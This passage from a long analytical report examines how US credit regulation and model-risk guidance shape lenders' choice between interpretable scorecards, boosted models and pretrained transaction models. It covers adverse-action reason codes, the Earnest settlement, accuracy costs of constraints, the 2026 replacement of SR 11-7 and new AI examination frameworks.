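In a harder check, changing the features named by the best tools also lowered the estimated risk by more than changing the most closely correlated alternatives. Yet even with these tools, changing all four features would have left about 87% of the applicants refused. The second test changed only those four features and left hundreds of others as they were, whereas someone who resembles the applicant on four features usually resembles her on many related ones. A notice can thus identify a real problem in the applicant's file and still be a poor guide to what would happen if she fixed it.

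The companies struggled when the researchers asked them directly for such a guide, which had to give a feasible way to get approved within twelve months, ideally with no more than four changes. For the complex models, the proposed changes often reversed the refusal only if there were many of them or they were implausibly large.

These results support the limited claim that the best tools identify features that did count against the applicant, and that counted more than close substitutes did. The tests cannot show that those features were the four most important, which matters because Regulation B's commentary forbids a lender to omit a principal reason. The data provider had also concealed the names of some features, so the researchers could not examine how a lender turns features into the words of a notice.

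### Why tools disagree about the same refusal

Blattner and colleagues found that the accurate tools mostly agreed on the reasons, especially when related features were treated as one, but had few reasons in common with the inaccurate tools. Some disagreement is legitimate because each tool depends on choices that the law leaves open.

Lenders must choose a reference group to compare refused applicants with, as they do with a scorecard. FinRegLab reports that many use approved applicants, while some use everyone who applied. Others use the best score the model can give, which has the advantage of keeping the reasons the same when the lender moves its approval cutoff.

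Correlated inputs cause a less obvious disagreement. Suppose card balances and total debt always rise and fall together, and a model receives both but uses only card balances. An applicant scores 60 points below average because her card balances are high. One version of the Shapley calculation varies each input independently and assigns all 60 points to card balances. Another fills in unknown inputs with values typical of similar applicants. Her high total debt then implies high card balances, so each input gets 30 points. The second answer may be useful for studying borrowers, but a notice that cited total debt would name a factor the model had ignored. Regulation B requires reasons that describe the factors actually scored, which favours the first version. According to FinRegLab, practitioners frequently use a method like the first for boosted trees.

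Lenders also differ in how they group features. In one of FinRegLab's examples, the four features that contribute most to an applicant's result all concern late card payments, on bank or store cards and over 30 or 90 days. A notice that listed them separately would give the same reason four times. If the lender adds them together, late payments account for 0.7 on the example's scale, and the notice can also list high utilisation (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). Both notices are accurate, but the second is more informative. Grouping can also make a notice too vague, for instance if a lender puts every problem under "poor credit history".

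Finally, some tools save time by sampling, so their results contain random error. A lender or vendor can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

### What large banks now choose

The main finding of FinRegLab's 2026 framework is that most lenders combine restrictions on the model with explanation tools, in widely varying proportions. Some firms restrict complexity by policy, while others first measure how much each restriction reduces accuracy. FinRegLab wrote the framework after discussions with Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony, in a group convened under a project of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The framework relies on what the banks chose to share and does not count how many lenders use each method.

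Banks tend to use fewer inputs than non-bank lenders, some of which use thousands. This is partly because of the duty to give reasons. Banks also worry that a model with many inputs will fit chance patterns in its training data, and they have to check the quality of every input for as long as they use the model. Computing power and the skills of compliance staff also affect how many inputs they use.

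The range of explanation methods has also narrowed. Some companies used to train a second, simpler model to imitate the complex one and took their reasons from the simpler model. FinRegLab now advises against this for notices, because the simpler model doesn't accurately reflect how much each variable mattered in the original. Lenders have moved towards Shapley values for boosted trees and a related method, integrated gradients, for neural networks. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a reference applicant to the refused one and adds up how much each input changes the score along the way.

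When a model learns a relationship that changes direction, a bank can impose monotonicity, or it can keep the relationship and write different reasons for people with too much credit and people with too little. Keeping the relationship preserves information that may help predict default, but the bank must then make sure each applicant gets the right wording. FinRegLab notes that some lenders exclude such relationships simply to make their notices easier to produce. In those cases the duty to give reasons affects the form of the model, even though the law would let the lender keep the relationship.

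To check a reason, a bank can replace all the refused applicant's values in that group of factors with those of a randomly chosen good applicant. If the reason is sound, the score should improve and the reason should drop down the list. The bank can then do the same for reasons left off the notice. If one of them improves the score more, the original ranking is suspect. This comes closer to checking for omitted reasons than the FinRegLab and Stanford tests did, although factors outside the group may still be related to those inside it.

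Some banks avoid much of the problem with a "second look". They assess everyone with a traditional model first, then apply a machine-learning model only to the people the traditional model refused. The second model can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse, so many lenders take the reasons for the notice from the traditional model alone. Others think the notice should explain why the second model did not approve the applicant either. The drawback is that the bank cannot use the more accurate model to screen out people whom the traditional model approved but who will default.

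### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations in a case about inaccurate reasons (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and terms. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

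Many of the alleged failures in the notices had little to do with complex mathematics. Employees who refused an application manually had to pick from a fixed menu of reasons. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the rank of the applicant's school. According to the attorney general, employees who could not find the true reason chose another one. Earnest later used a separate model to generate reasons automatically, but this model sometimes produced no specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without knowing how it had reached that decision.

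The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. Its early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with variables and weights chosen by staff. Until September 2017 the scorecard counted the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A later model for new student loans was designed at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions. The scorecard's simple form made it readable to anyone but did not prevent the problems the state alleged.

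Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year and keep an inventory of their algorithms, data and parameters. It may no longer use school rank or the college default rate as inputs. It must also submit a compliance report to the attorney general, then another each year for three years.

One term of the settlement directly concerns model form, requiring Earnest to adopt "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting". Regulation B doesn't require this of any lender. The settlement binds only Earnest and does not define "interpretable". A scorecard would presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether a boosted model with Shapley-based reasons would. Zest AI's objection that the word has no accepted meaning is fairly strong here. The next term may be harder to meet, because Earnest must be able to validate each reason on every notice.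 Average results across 3,000 applicants, such as those in the FinRegLab and Stanford tests, would not be enough.

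## What the restrictions cost in accuracy and lending

A lender that restricts its model's form can lose accuracy by using logistic regression instead of boosting, or by adding monotonicity constraints to a boosted model. People attribute both losses to interpretability, but the loss from the constraints is smaller. On large sets of consumer loans the constraints hardly reduce accuracy, whereas logistic regression had an AUC about 2% lower than boosting in a recent American study.

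### Adding constraints to boosting

Koklev measured the cost of monotonicity constraints in December 2025, using five public datasets and three boosting libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and a third called CatBoost). For each of the fifteen combinations, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, on the same data, and compared them on the same test cases. The "price of monotonicity" is the percentage of the score that the constraints remove:

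price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

If AUC falls from 0.780 to 0.773, the relative loss is 0.007 / 0.780, or 0.9%. The average loss was also 0.9% for XGBoost and LightGBM, and it was 0.6% for CatBoost. Percentages of AUC make losses look small because random guessing already scores 0.5. The same fall is 2.5% of the model's 0.280 advantage over guessing.

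Koklev measured the accuracy of the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each borrower's predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). A lower score is better. If a model gives five borrowers a 20% risk each and one of them defaults, the score is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16. If the model had given each of them 10%, the score would be (0.81 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.17, or about 6% worse.

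The average results across the three libraries were:

| Dataset | Cases | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (US online loans) | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
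| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Koklev estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which draws 1,000 random samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and scores both models on each. Pairing matters because an unusually difficult sample lowers both scores and leaves the gap largely unchanged. On the German test set, which had only 300 loans, CatBoost's result ranged from a 1.9% gain to a 0.8% loss. LightGBM's loss on the Polish data ranged from 1.3% to 4.6%. These ranges don't reflect how the results would change with different training data.

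Koklev suggests that the Polish models performed worse because they had many constraints relative to the amount of data. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of more constraints from the effect of less data, and the largest had just three constrained inputs. Give Me Some Credit is better evidence that constraints do little harm, since they covered most of its inputs and the loss was only 0.2%. But lenders sometimes constrain nearly every input, as in the model with 187 of 192 inputs constrained in the earlier FinRegLab and Stanford tests, and none of Koklev's datasets is similar.

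The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the constraints run in the right direction. When Koklev deliberately reversed them in XGBoost, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the loss on Give Me Some Credit rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. In the main tests, Koklev had constrained only inputs with a clear direction and left the ambiguous ones free. If a regulator required monotonicity for every input, accuracy would probably fall by more than it did in those tests.

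### Which borrowers gain and lose

*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) uses Lending Club data to compare XGBoost's estimates of individual borrowers' default risk with and without constraints. The constraints tended to move estimates towards the average. Estimates fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which would explain why the constrained model was less accurate. The most important inputs stayed much the same.

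The researchers concluded that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. Whether that holds depends on where the lender sets its cut-off. Suppose the average risk is 20%, and the constraints move every estimate one-twentieth of the way towards it. A lender that accepts risks up to 25% would now approve an applicant whose estimate falls from 25.2% to 24.9%. A lender that accepts risks only up to 15% would now refuse an applicant whose estimate rises from 14.8% to 15.1%.

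Either lender could reverse such a uniform shift by moving its cut-off. The uneven part of the shift is harder to correct, because the model has become worse at telling future defaulters from everyone else. As a result, some defaulters get loans they would not otherwise have received, though a loan they cannot repay may not benefit them. The lender bears the loss or passes it on to other borrowers through higher interest rates.

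### Using logistic regression instead of boosting

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for FinRegLab, measured what lenders lose by staying with logistic regression. They combined anonymous records from a national credit bureau with information about the same people's bank accounts, and predicted how borrowers would perform on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. For each set of data they built a logistic regression and an XGBoost model. They then simulated a cautious lender that approves only applicants whose estimated risk is 3% or less:

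| Data in the model | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, XGBoost | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau records | 0.865 | 0.883 | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Bureau records and bank accounts | 0.868 | 0.885 | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| Traditional credit score and bank accounts | 0.870 | 0.872 | 66.2% | 65.6% |

With bureau records, boosting raised AUC by about 2% and the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points, so nearly 4% more people were approved. The share of eventual defaulters who were approved fell by at least 9%. Zhao and Cochran calculate that 4% more approvals would have meant roughly two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages in 2023.

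Model form mattered more than new data in this comparison. Adding bank account information to the logistic regression raised AUC by 0.003, while switching to XGBoost on the original bureau records raised it by 0.018. But when the bureau data had already been condensed into a traditional score, switching to XGBoost added only 0.002, and approvals fell slightly. The score's developers had presumably found most of the useful patterns in the bureau records.

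Approvals rose for cautious lenders. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, boosting had little effect on total approvals or reduced them, but it cut approvals of future defaulters more, so those lenders would benefit mainly from making fewer bad loans.

FinRegLab reports gains of up to 2% in accuracy and up to 4% in approvals. The sample, however, contained few people with little or no credit history and skewed towards people with good scores and higher incomes. Because of the pandemic, the researchers tracked repayment for only twelve months and had no separate stable period for testing the models. They also gave the machine-learning models large numbers of inputs to maximise accuracy, while many lenders use far fewer. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, both large lenders, supported the work.

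Other data have produced much larger gains. Central Banking's *Paper offers method for evaluating machine learning models* quotes a Bank of Spain paper by Alonso and Carbó that put the possible gain in classification power at "up to 20%". A lender cannot assume that either figure applies to its own customers.

FinRegLab's and Koklev's results together suggest that a large lender could adopt boosting, constrain the inputs whose effect has a clear direction, and keep most of the improvement over logistic regression. The two studies used different data, so subtracting one percentage from the other would give false precision. Even so, requiring logistic regression would probably reduce such a lender's accuracy several times as much as requiring sensible monotonicity constraints.

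### Why simple models do well

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that complex classifiers bring smaller practical gains than researchers claim. Part of the argument is about diminishing returns. Suppose each of d inputs has correlation τ with the outcome and correlation ρ with every other input. A linear model then explains this share of the variation in the outcome:

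dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input, one input explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, two explain 33% and three explain 37.5%. No number of inputs can explain more than 50%. Each input is equally informative on its own, but most of the information in a later one is already in the model. Hand applied the same reasoning to model complexity, arguing that simple models capture the largest patterns, so complex models can add only smaller ones.

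Hand tested this on ten randomly chosen datasets, none of them about lending, by comparing an old linear method with the best published result. On one set of medical data, the error rate was 35.0% when everyone was assigned to the larger group, 22.1% with the linear method and 19.8% with the best method. The linear method therefore achieved 12.9 of the best method's 15.2 percentage points of improvement, or 85%, which was the lowest share in the ten datasets.

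That measure can make the linear method look better than it is when the best error rate is very low. In another dataset, the linear method made 91% of the possible improvement but had nearly six times as many errors as the best method, 8.3% against 1.4%. Hand acknowledged this and replied that differences affecting so few cases could easily disappear in practice.

A small advantage in accuracy can disappear as borrowers change. Hand compared the linear method with a decision tree, using records of personal loans from a large British bank in the 1990s. He fitted both models to a sample of the first 5,000 customers and applied them to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans lasted two years, the bank would not have known how the first 5,000 had turned out until roughly that point, so much of the tree's advantage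 would have gone before the bank could use it.

Other statisticians accepted only part of this. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers oversell new methods but denied that this showed a lack of important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that the advances were substantial but maintained that their practical value was smaller than people claimed. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, gave more evidence of diminishing returns but also described a way to compare models when nobody knows the future default rate or the cost of each type of error. By this method, a small improvement can still be worthwhile if it holds across the likely conditions. Hand's lending example also used a single decision tree, a much weaker method than boosting.

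A 2018 contest supported the case for simple models in credit. In its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model of repayment on home equity credit lines and then explain it. A team at Duke University that included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin submitted an interpretable additive model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. The dataset had only about 10,000 borrowers and 23 inputs, which were already summaries of credit files, such as the number of late payments. The result therefore provides little evidence about models that learn from millions of unprocessed records.

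### Raw transactions and pretrained models

Lenders have begun to train such models. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describe one at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. Their model, nuFormer, contains a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and they built it in three steps:

1. They converted each transaction into a short series of symbols for its direction, size, date and description.
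2. They trained the transformer to predict the next symbol in customers' histories. This step, called pretraining, needs no information about defaults.
3. They joined the transformer to a second network that reads 291 conventional inputs, including credit bureau scores, and trained the two together to predict serious late payment six months ahead.

The combined model's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of Nubank's existing LightGBM model. Some of the conventional inputs already summarised the same transactions, so the improvement came from better use of existing data. It was about three times the gain from a typical successful model launch at the bank. LightGBM already uses boosting, so a lender confined to logistic regression might forgo both the gain from boosting and this further one. Nubank now uses the combined model for all customers in one market, more than 100 million people.

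The gain held steady in a test that extended six months beyond the training period. This is some evidence against Hand's prediction that a complex model's advantage fades, although six months is much shorter than the delay in the British example.

The conventional inputs were still essential. In a smaller experiment, the transformer alone scored 2.8% below the combined model, while a model with only the conventional inputs scored 1.0% below it. A version that started from Qwen3, a general language model with four billion parameters, took nine times as long to train as Nubank's own model and was slightly less accurate.

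In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains at Revolut, a British financial technology company. They pretrained models on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, trades and activity in the company's app. For credit scoring, the smallest version raised AUC by 6.2% over Revolut's earlier model, and one with a hundred times as many parameters raised it by 12.4%, so added complexity was still producing large gains. However, Revolut tested the credit models only on past data and withheld the actual AUC values. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how good the new models are, because a large percentage gain is easier to achieve against a weak earlier model.

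The Revolut researchers also froze the pretrained model and fed the list of numbers it produced for each user into a logistic regression. Adapting the largest model itself to credit scoring improved AUC by only another 1.5%, so the logistic regression must have had an AUC about 11% higher than the earlier model. A rule requiring the final model to be a logistic regression would have preserved most of the gain but done almost nothing for transparency, because the inputs would be numbers with no meaning to an applicant.

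Monotonicity constraints would be hard to apply to these models, because the name of a shop or the order of two payments has no natural high or low value. The developer could still constrain the conventional inputs.

*CADENCE* (2026) lists similar pretrained transaction models at Visa and the fraud-detection company Featurespace. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a live test on payment risk, a pretrained model caught 30% of risky transactions and a regularly updated XGBoost model caught 7%. Fraud may suit sequence models unusually well, so this result is weak evidence about loan defaults.

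Pretraining has also improved predictions from ordinary tables, though by less. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, which its developers pretrained on other tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives it data on new applicants and on past borrowers and their outcomes, and it returns the applicants' default probabilities without further training. Its average AUC was 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method.

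The advantage was largest when data were scarce, as the following results from subsets of the larger datasets show:

| Cases available | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 30,000 | Not given here | 0.754 | 0.763 |

The lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009 as the data grew, so Hand's argument still describes large tables of conventional inputs fairly well. The researchers also compressed tables with more than 99 inputs before running any model, which may have handicapped methods such as CatBoost that split on individual characteristics.

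TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. Baesens and colleagues point out that this matters less for approving loans, which depends on how borrowers are ranked, than for internal ratings used in risk management. A bank can correct the estimates afterwards, but it cannot impose monotonicity in the usual way because it does not train the model.

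### Costs that accuracy studies leave out

All these comparisons depend on borrowers whose outcomes the researchers could observe. Lenders rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, a problem Hand also raised. Estimates of extra approvals are therefore least certain for the applicants whom only the new model would accept. Zhao and Cochran also left out later changes in marketing and pricing, which could increase the benefits of a more accurate model.

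The studies do not count the cost of validation or of the staff who document models, check reasons and answer supervisors' questions. *Machine learning in credit risk* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2022) proposed a framework for supervisors to weigh better predictions against the cost of evaluating the models. Much of the compliance work is similar for large and small loan portfolios, so it is probably a greater burden for small lenders. FinRegLab reports that smaller lenders may doubt their ability to manage machine learning of any type. Some lenders that adopt it keep to traditional data because they worry about the compliance work of changing the model and the data at once.

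Restrictions can also cause losses by delaying a model. Nubank estimated that nuFormer improved an internal measure of long-term performance by as much as the bank's modelling work usually does in a year. If a review had delayed the model by a year, the bank would have gone without roughly that much improvement for the year, even if the reviewer had then approved the model unchanged. A benchmark that compares two finished models would not show this loss.

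The hardest loss to measure comes from models that nobody builds. *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire (IRB)* (2024), a discussion note from the French banking supervisor ACPR, described machine learning in banks' internal capital models as "currently marginal" but potentially useful for prediction. Banks may have avoided it because they expected supervisors to object, or because the likely gains did not justify the expense. Neither the low rate of adoption nor accuracy studies can show which explanation is right.

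## How model risk guidance favours models that can be checked

Before a bank uses a credit model, it also has to satisfy its own reviewers and its supervisor that the model works. From April 2011 to April 2026, the main US standard for this was guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance did not prohibit any type of model, but it called for people other than the developers to understand and test each one, which takes more work when the model is complex.

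### A loan model's route to approval

Suppose a bank approves personal loans with a scorecard of 12 characteristics, derived from a logistic regression. Its analysts want to replace it with a boosted model with 300 inputs and 500 trees. Both models go through the same stages.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing. This takes about the same work for either model, unless some of the 300 inputs come from other models that need their own entries.

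The developers then document the model's purpose, data, method and limits. They can print the whole scorecard on a page or two. The boosted model contains 4,000 values if each tree sorts applicants into eight groups, and a reader would learn little from a printout of them. The developers therefore have to explain how they built the boosted model, including where each of the 300 inputs came from and which constraints they imposed.

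The largest difference comes when a validator assesses conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design makes sense. On the scorecard, she can check that each of the 12 characteristics affects the score in a plausible direction, and she can look for interactions among the 66 possible pairs. The boosted model has 44,850 pairs, so she has to rely on summaries, samples and comparisons with simpler models. With monotonicity constraints, she at least doesn't have to check the direction of each constrained input's effect.

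Outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with results, is little harder for a complex model than for a simple one. If a model predicts that 5% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 500 defaults. If 560 default, the excess is about 2.75 standard deviations (√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21.8), assuming defaults are independent, and the validator would investigate. In practice defaults rise together in a recession, so she would also check whether the economy had changed. She can do all this without knowing how the model works. But results on new loans take a year or more to arrive, so before launch she can test the model only on past data.

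Under the 2011 guidance, this review had to amount to "effective challenge". According to Orrick, that depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, and the guidance discussed their reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. The bank therefore needs someone who understands boosting, did not build the model and can get it changed. A large bank may have a department of such people, but at a small bank the only analyst who understands boosting might be the one who built the model.

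After launch, the bank monitors the model for changes in its data or accuracy. Suppose it tests every input once a month, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The scorecard will produce a false alarm about once every eight months, while the boosted model will produce about three a month, and staff have to investigate each one. The extra work comes from the number of inputs, so a boosted model with 12 inputs would avoid it.

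### Validation as a fixed cost

Suppose validating and monitoring the boosted model costs an extra $600,000 a year, however many loans a bank makes, and its better predictions save $5 per loan. A bank then breaks even at 120,000 loans a year. A bank that makes a million loans gains $4.4 million, and one that makes 20,000 loses $500,000. These figures are invented, but they show how guidance that applies equally to every model can lead small banks to keep their scorecards and large banks to replace them.

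Orrick, a law firm that advises financial companies, says the guidance led to "substantial compliance investment" in periodic validation, documentation and organisation, but gives no amount. It adds that, according to the industry and the OCC, the guidance was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already tried to correct this in 2025 by telling community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, according to a footnote in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

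### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden", and the banks' trade association welcomed it. The main changes were:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
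| Definition of a model | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The guidance still applies to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, for example because they use many complex models. A small bank that adopts boosting across its lending could therefore come back into scope.

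The new definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A points table would probably fall outside the definition if a manager chose its weights from experience, but inside it if the same weights came from a regression. The word "complex" leaves some doubt about whether very simple regressions count, but the Federal Reserve confirms that the principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models" and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI takes actions on a user's behalf.

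The agencies still list complexity among the factors that increase a model's inherent risk, so a bank would normally rate the boosted model as riskier than the scorecard. How thoroughly the bank reviews a model also depends on materiality, which combines the model's purpose with its importance to the bank's decisions. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial, but it could hardly classify its main lending model as immaterial.

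The new text is more favourable to complex models on conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may sometimes be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. The validator in the example could use Shapley values to see what drives the boosted model's predictions, then examine the applicants on whom the boosted model and the scorecard disagree. The agencies also allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank considers safeguards such as limits on the model's use.

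The agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not do so. A footnote in the joint text supports the narrower reading, because it preserves the agencies' power to act against legal violations and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner should no longer criticise a bank merely because a validation report is missing, but can still act if the bank makes unsafe loans because nobody tested the model.

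### Why the newest systems fall outside

The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance covers a regression that sets credit card limits but not a language model that reads loan applications and recommends refusals. A bank must choose controls for the language model under its general risk management, and laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still apply to the refusals.

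There is a practical case for the exclusion, because validation suits a model that gives the same number for the same inputs and stays unchanged between reviews. A language model produces text, may answer the same question differently on another occasion, and may change when its supplier updates it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is advancing so quickly, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks.

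*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that rigid application of the 2011 guidance was slowing the careful use of language models. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI, and the bank will have to work out for itself what counts as a good answer.

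The article is most persuasive on agents. The 2011 guidance dealt with individual models, each with a named owner and validator, but one agent's output may be the next agent's input. A validator who tested the agents separately would miss how errors accumulate along the chain. If five agents in a chain are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chain is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

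The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classified the 2011 guidance as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This meant that the agencies should have submitted the guidance to Congress, but it did not make the guidance enforceable against banks, because the act's definition of a rule includes non-binding guidance. The article is therefore less convincing when it argues from this classification that the guidance carried full supervisory force whatever its label.

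It is also unclear which models the exclusion covers, because the footnote that excludes generative AI does not define the term. Nubank's transaction model, for example, learned to predict the next symbol in a customer's history, much as a language model learns to predict text, but the bank uses it to estimate the risk of default. If a US bank built a similar model, its use would suggest that the guidance applies, but the bank could argue that the model is excluded because of how it was trained.

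In April, the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies apparently still had not published it in the autumn.

### What examiners now ask

Examiners began asking about AI before they had new guidance. By June they were doing so during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that they asked how banks used and monitored advanced models and what limits they placed on them.

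The guidance in Schroeder's title is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The OCC issued it on 4 November as a framework for examiners. It is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it covers uses that include credit decisions. It sets no requirements for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks need not assess themselves against it. But Schroeder observes that banks usually follow such documents closely.

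Some of the framework resembles the older process. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might document before deployment:

- what the system is and is not designed to do
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may access
- what actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

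Human review can mean approving each output before the bank uses it, or watching the system and being able to intervene. Principles from the model risk guidance "may be instructive", but the bank can adapt them to systems that change often or give varying answers.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication". A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft documents. Explainability is one factor among many. For a boosted lending model, however, the April guidance still treats complexity as a source of risk in itself. A bank could therefore face more questions about the form of its boosted model than about that of a much larger language model. A language model that refused loans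 would still rate as high-risk because of its consequences.

State regulators have their own framework, released by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors on 16 September. It is for examinations of state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-bank firms, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The framework also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Its coverage of non-bank firms matters for credit because the federal guidance does not apply directly to the many online lenders that are not banks.

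Officials disagree about whether this is enough. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter treatment of low-risk AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools. State attorneys general, by contrast, want Congress to reverse the agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

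### Canada and the United Kingdom

CRA describes national approaches to model risk as increasingly divergent. Canada's federal financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect in May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, so a Canadian bank cannot treat a generative system as outside the guideline merely because the technology is new.

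In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, but it covers all their models, including those used only for lending decisions. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. Like its American and Canadian counterparts, the statement bans no model form. Banks must rate each model's complexity, however, and for AI the rating may take account of how well people can interpret and explain the model.

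## Bank capital models: permission, gaming and withdrawal

A bank funds most of its lending with borrowed money and the rest with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs losses. Regulators set a minimum amount of capital. Since 2007, under the internal ratings-based approach, banks with their supervisor's permission have calculated part of that minimum from their own estimates of credit risk. Lower estimates reduce the capital they need, so banks have a reason to prefer them. Researchers found signs that banks responded to this incentive, and in 2017 the Basel Committee cut back the use of internal models.

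### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The first Basel agreement, of 1988, gave every asset one of five fixed risk weights between 0% and 100%. An ordinary company loan was weighted at 100%, so €100 of lending counted as €100 of risk-weighted assets. The bank needed capital of 8% of that, or €8. Loans to weak and strong companies had the same weight, so a bank could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to weak ones.

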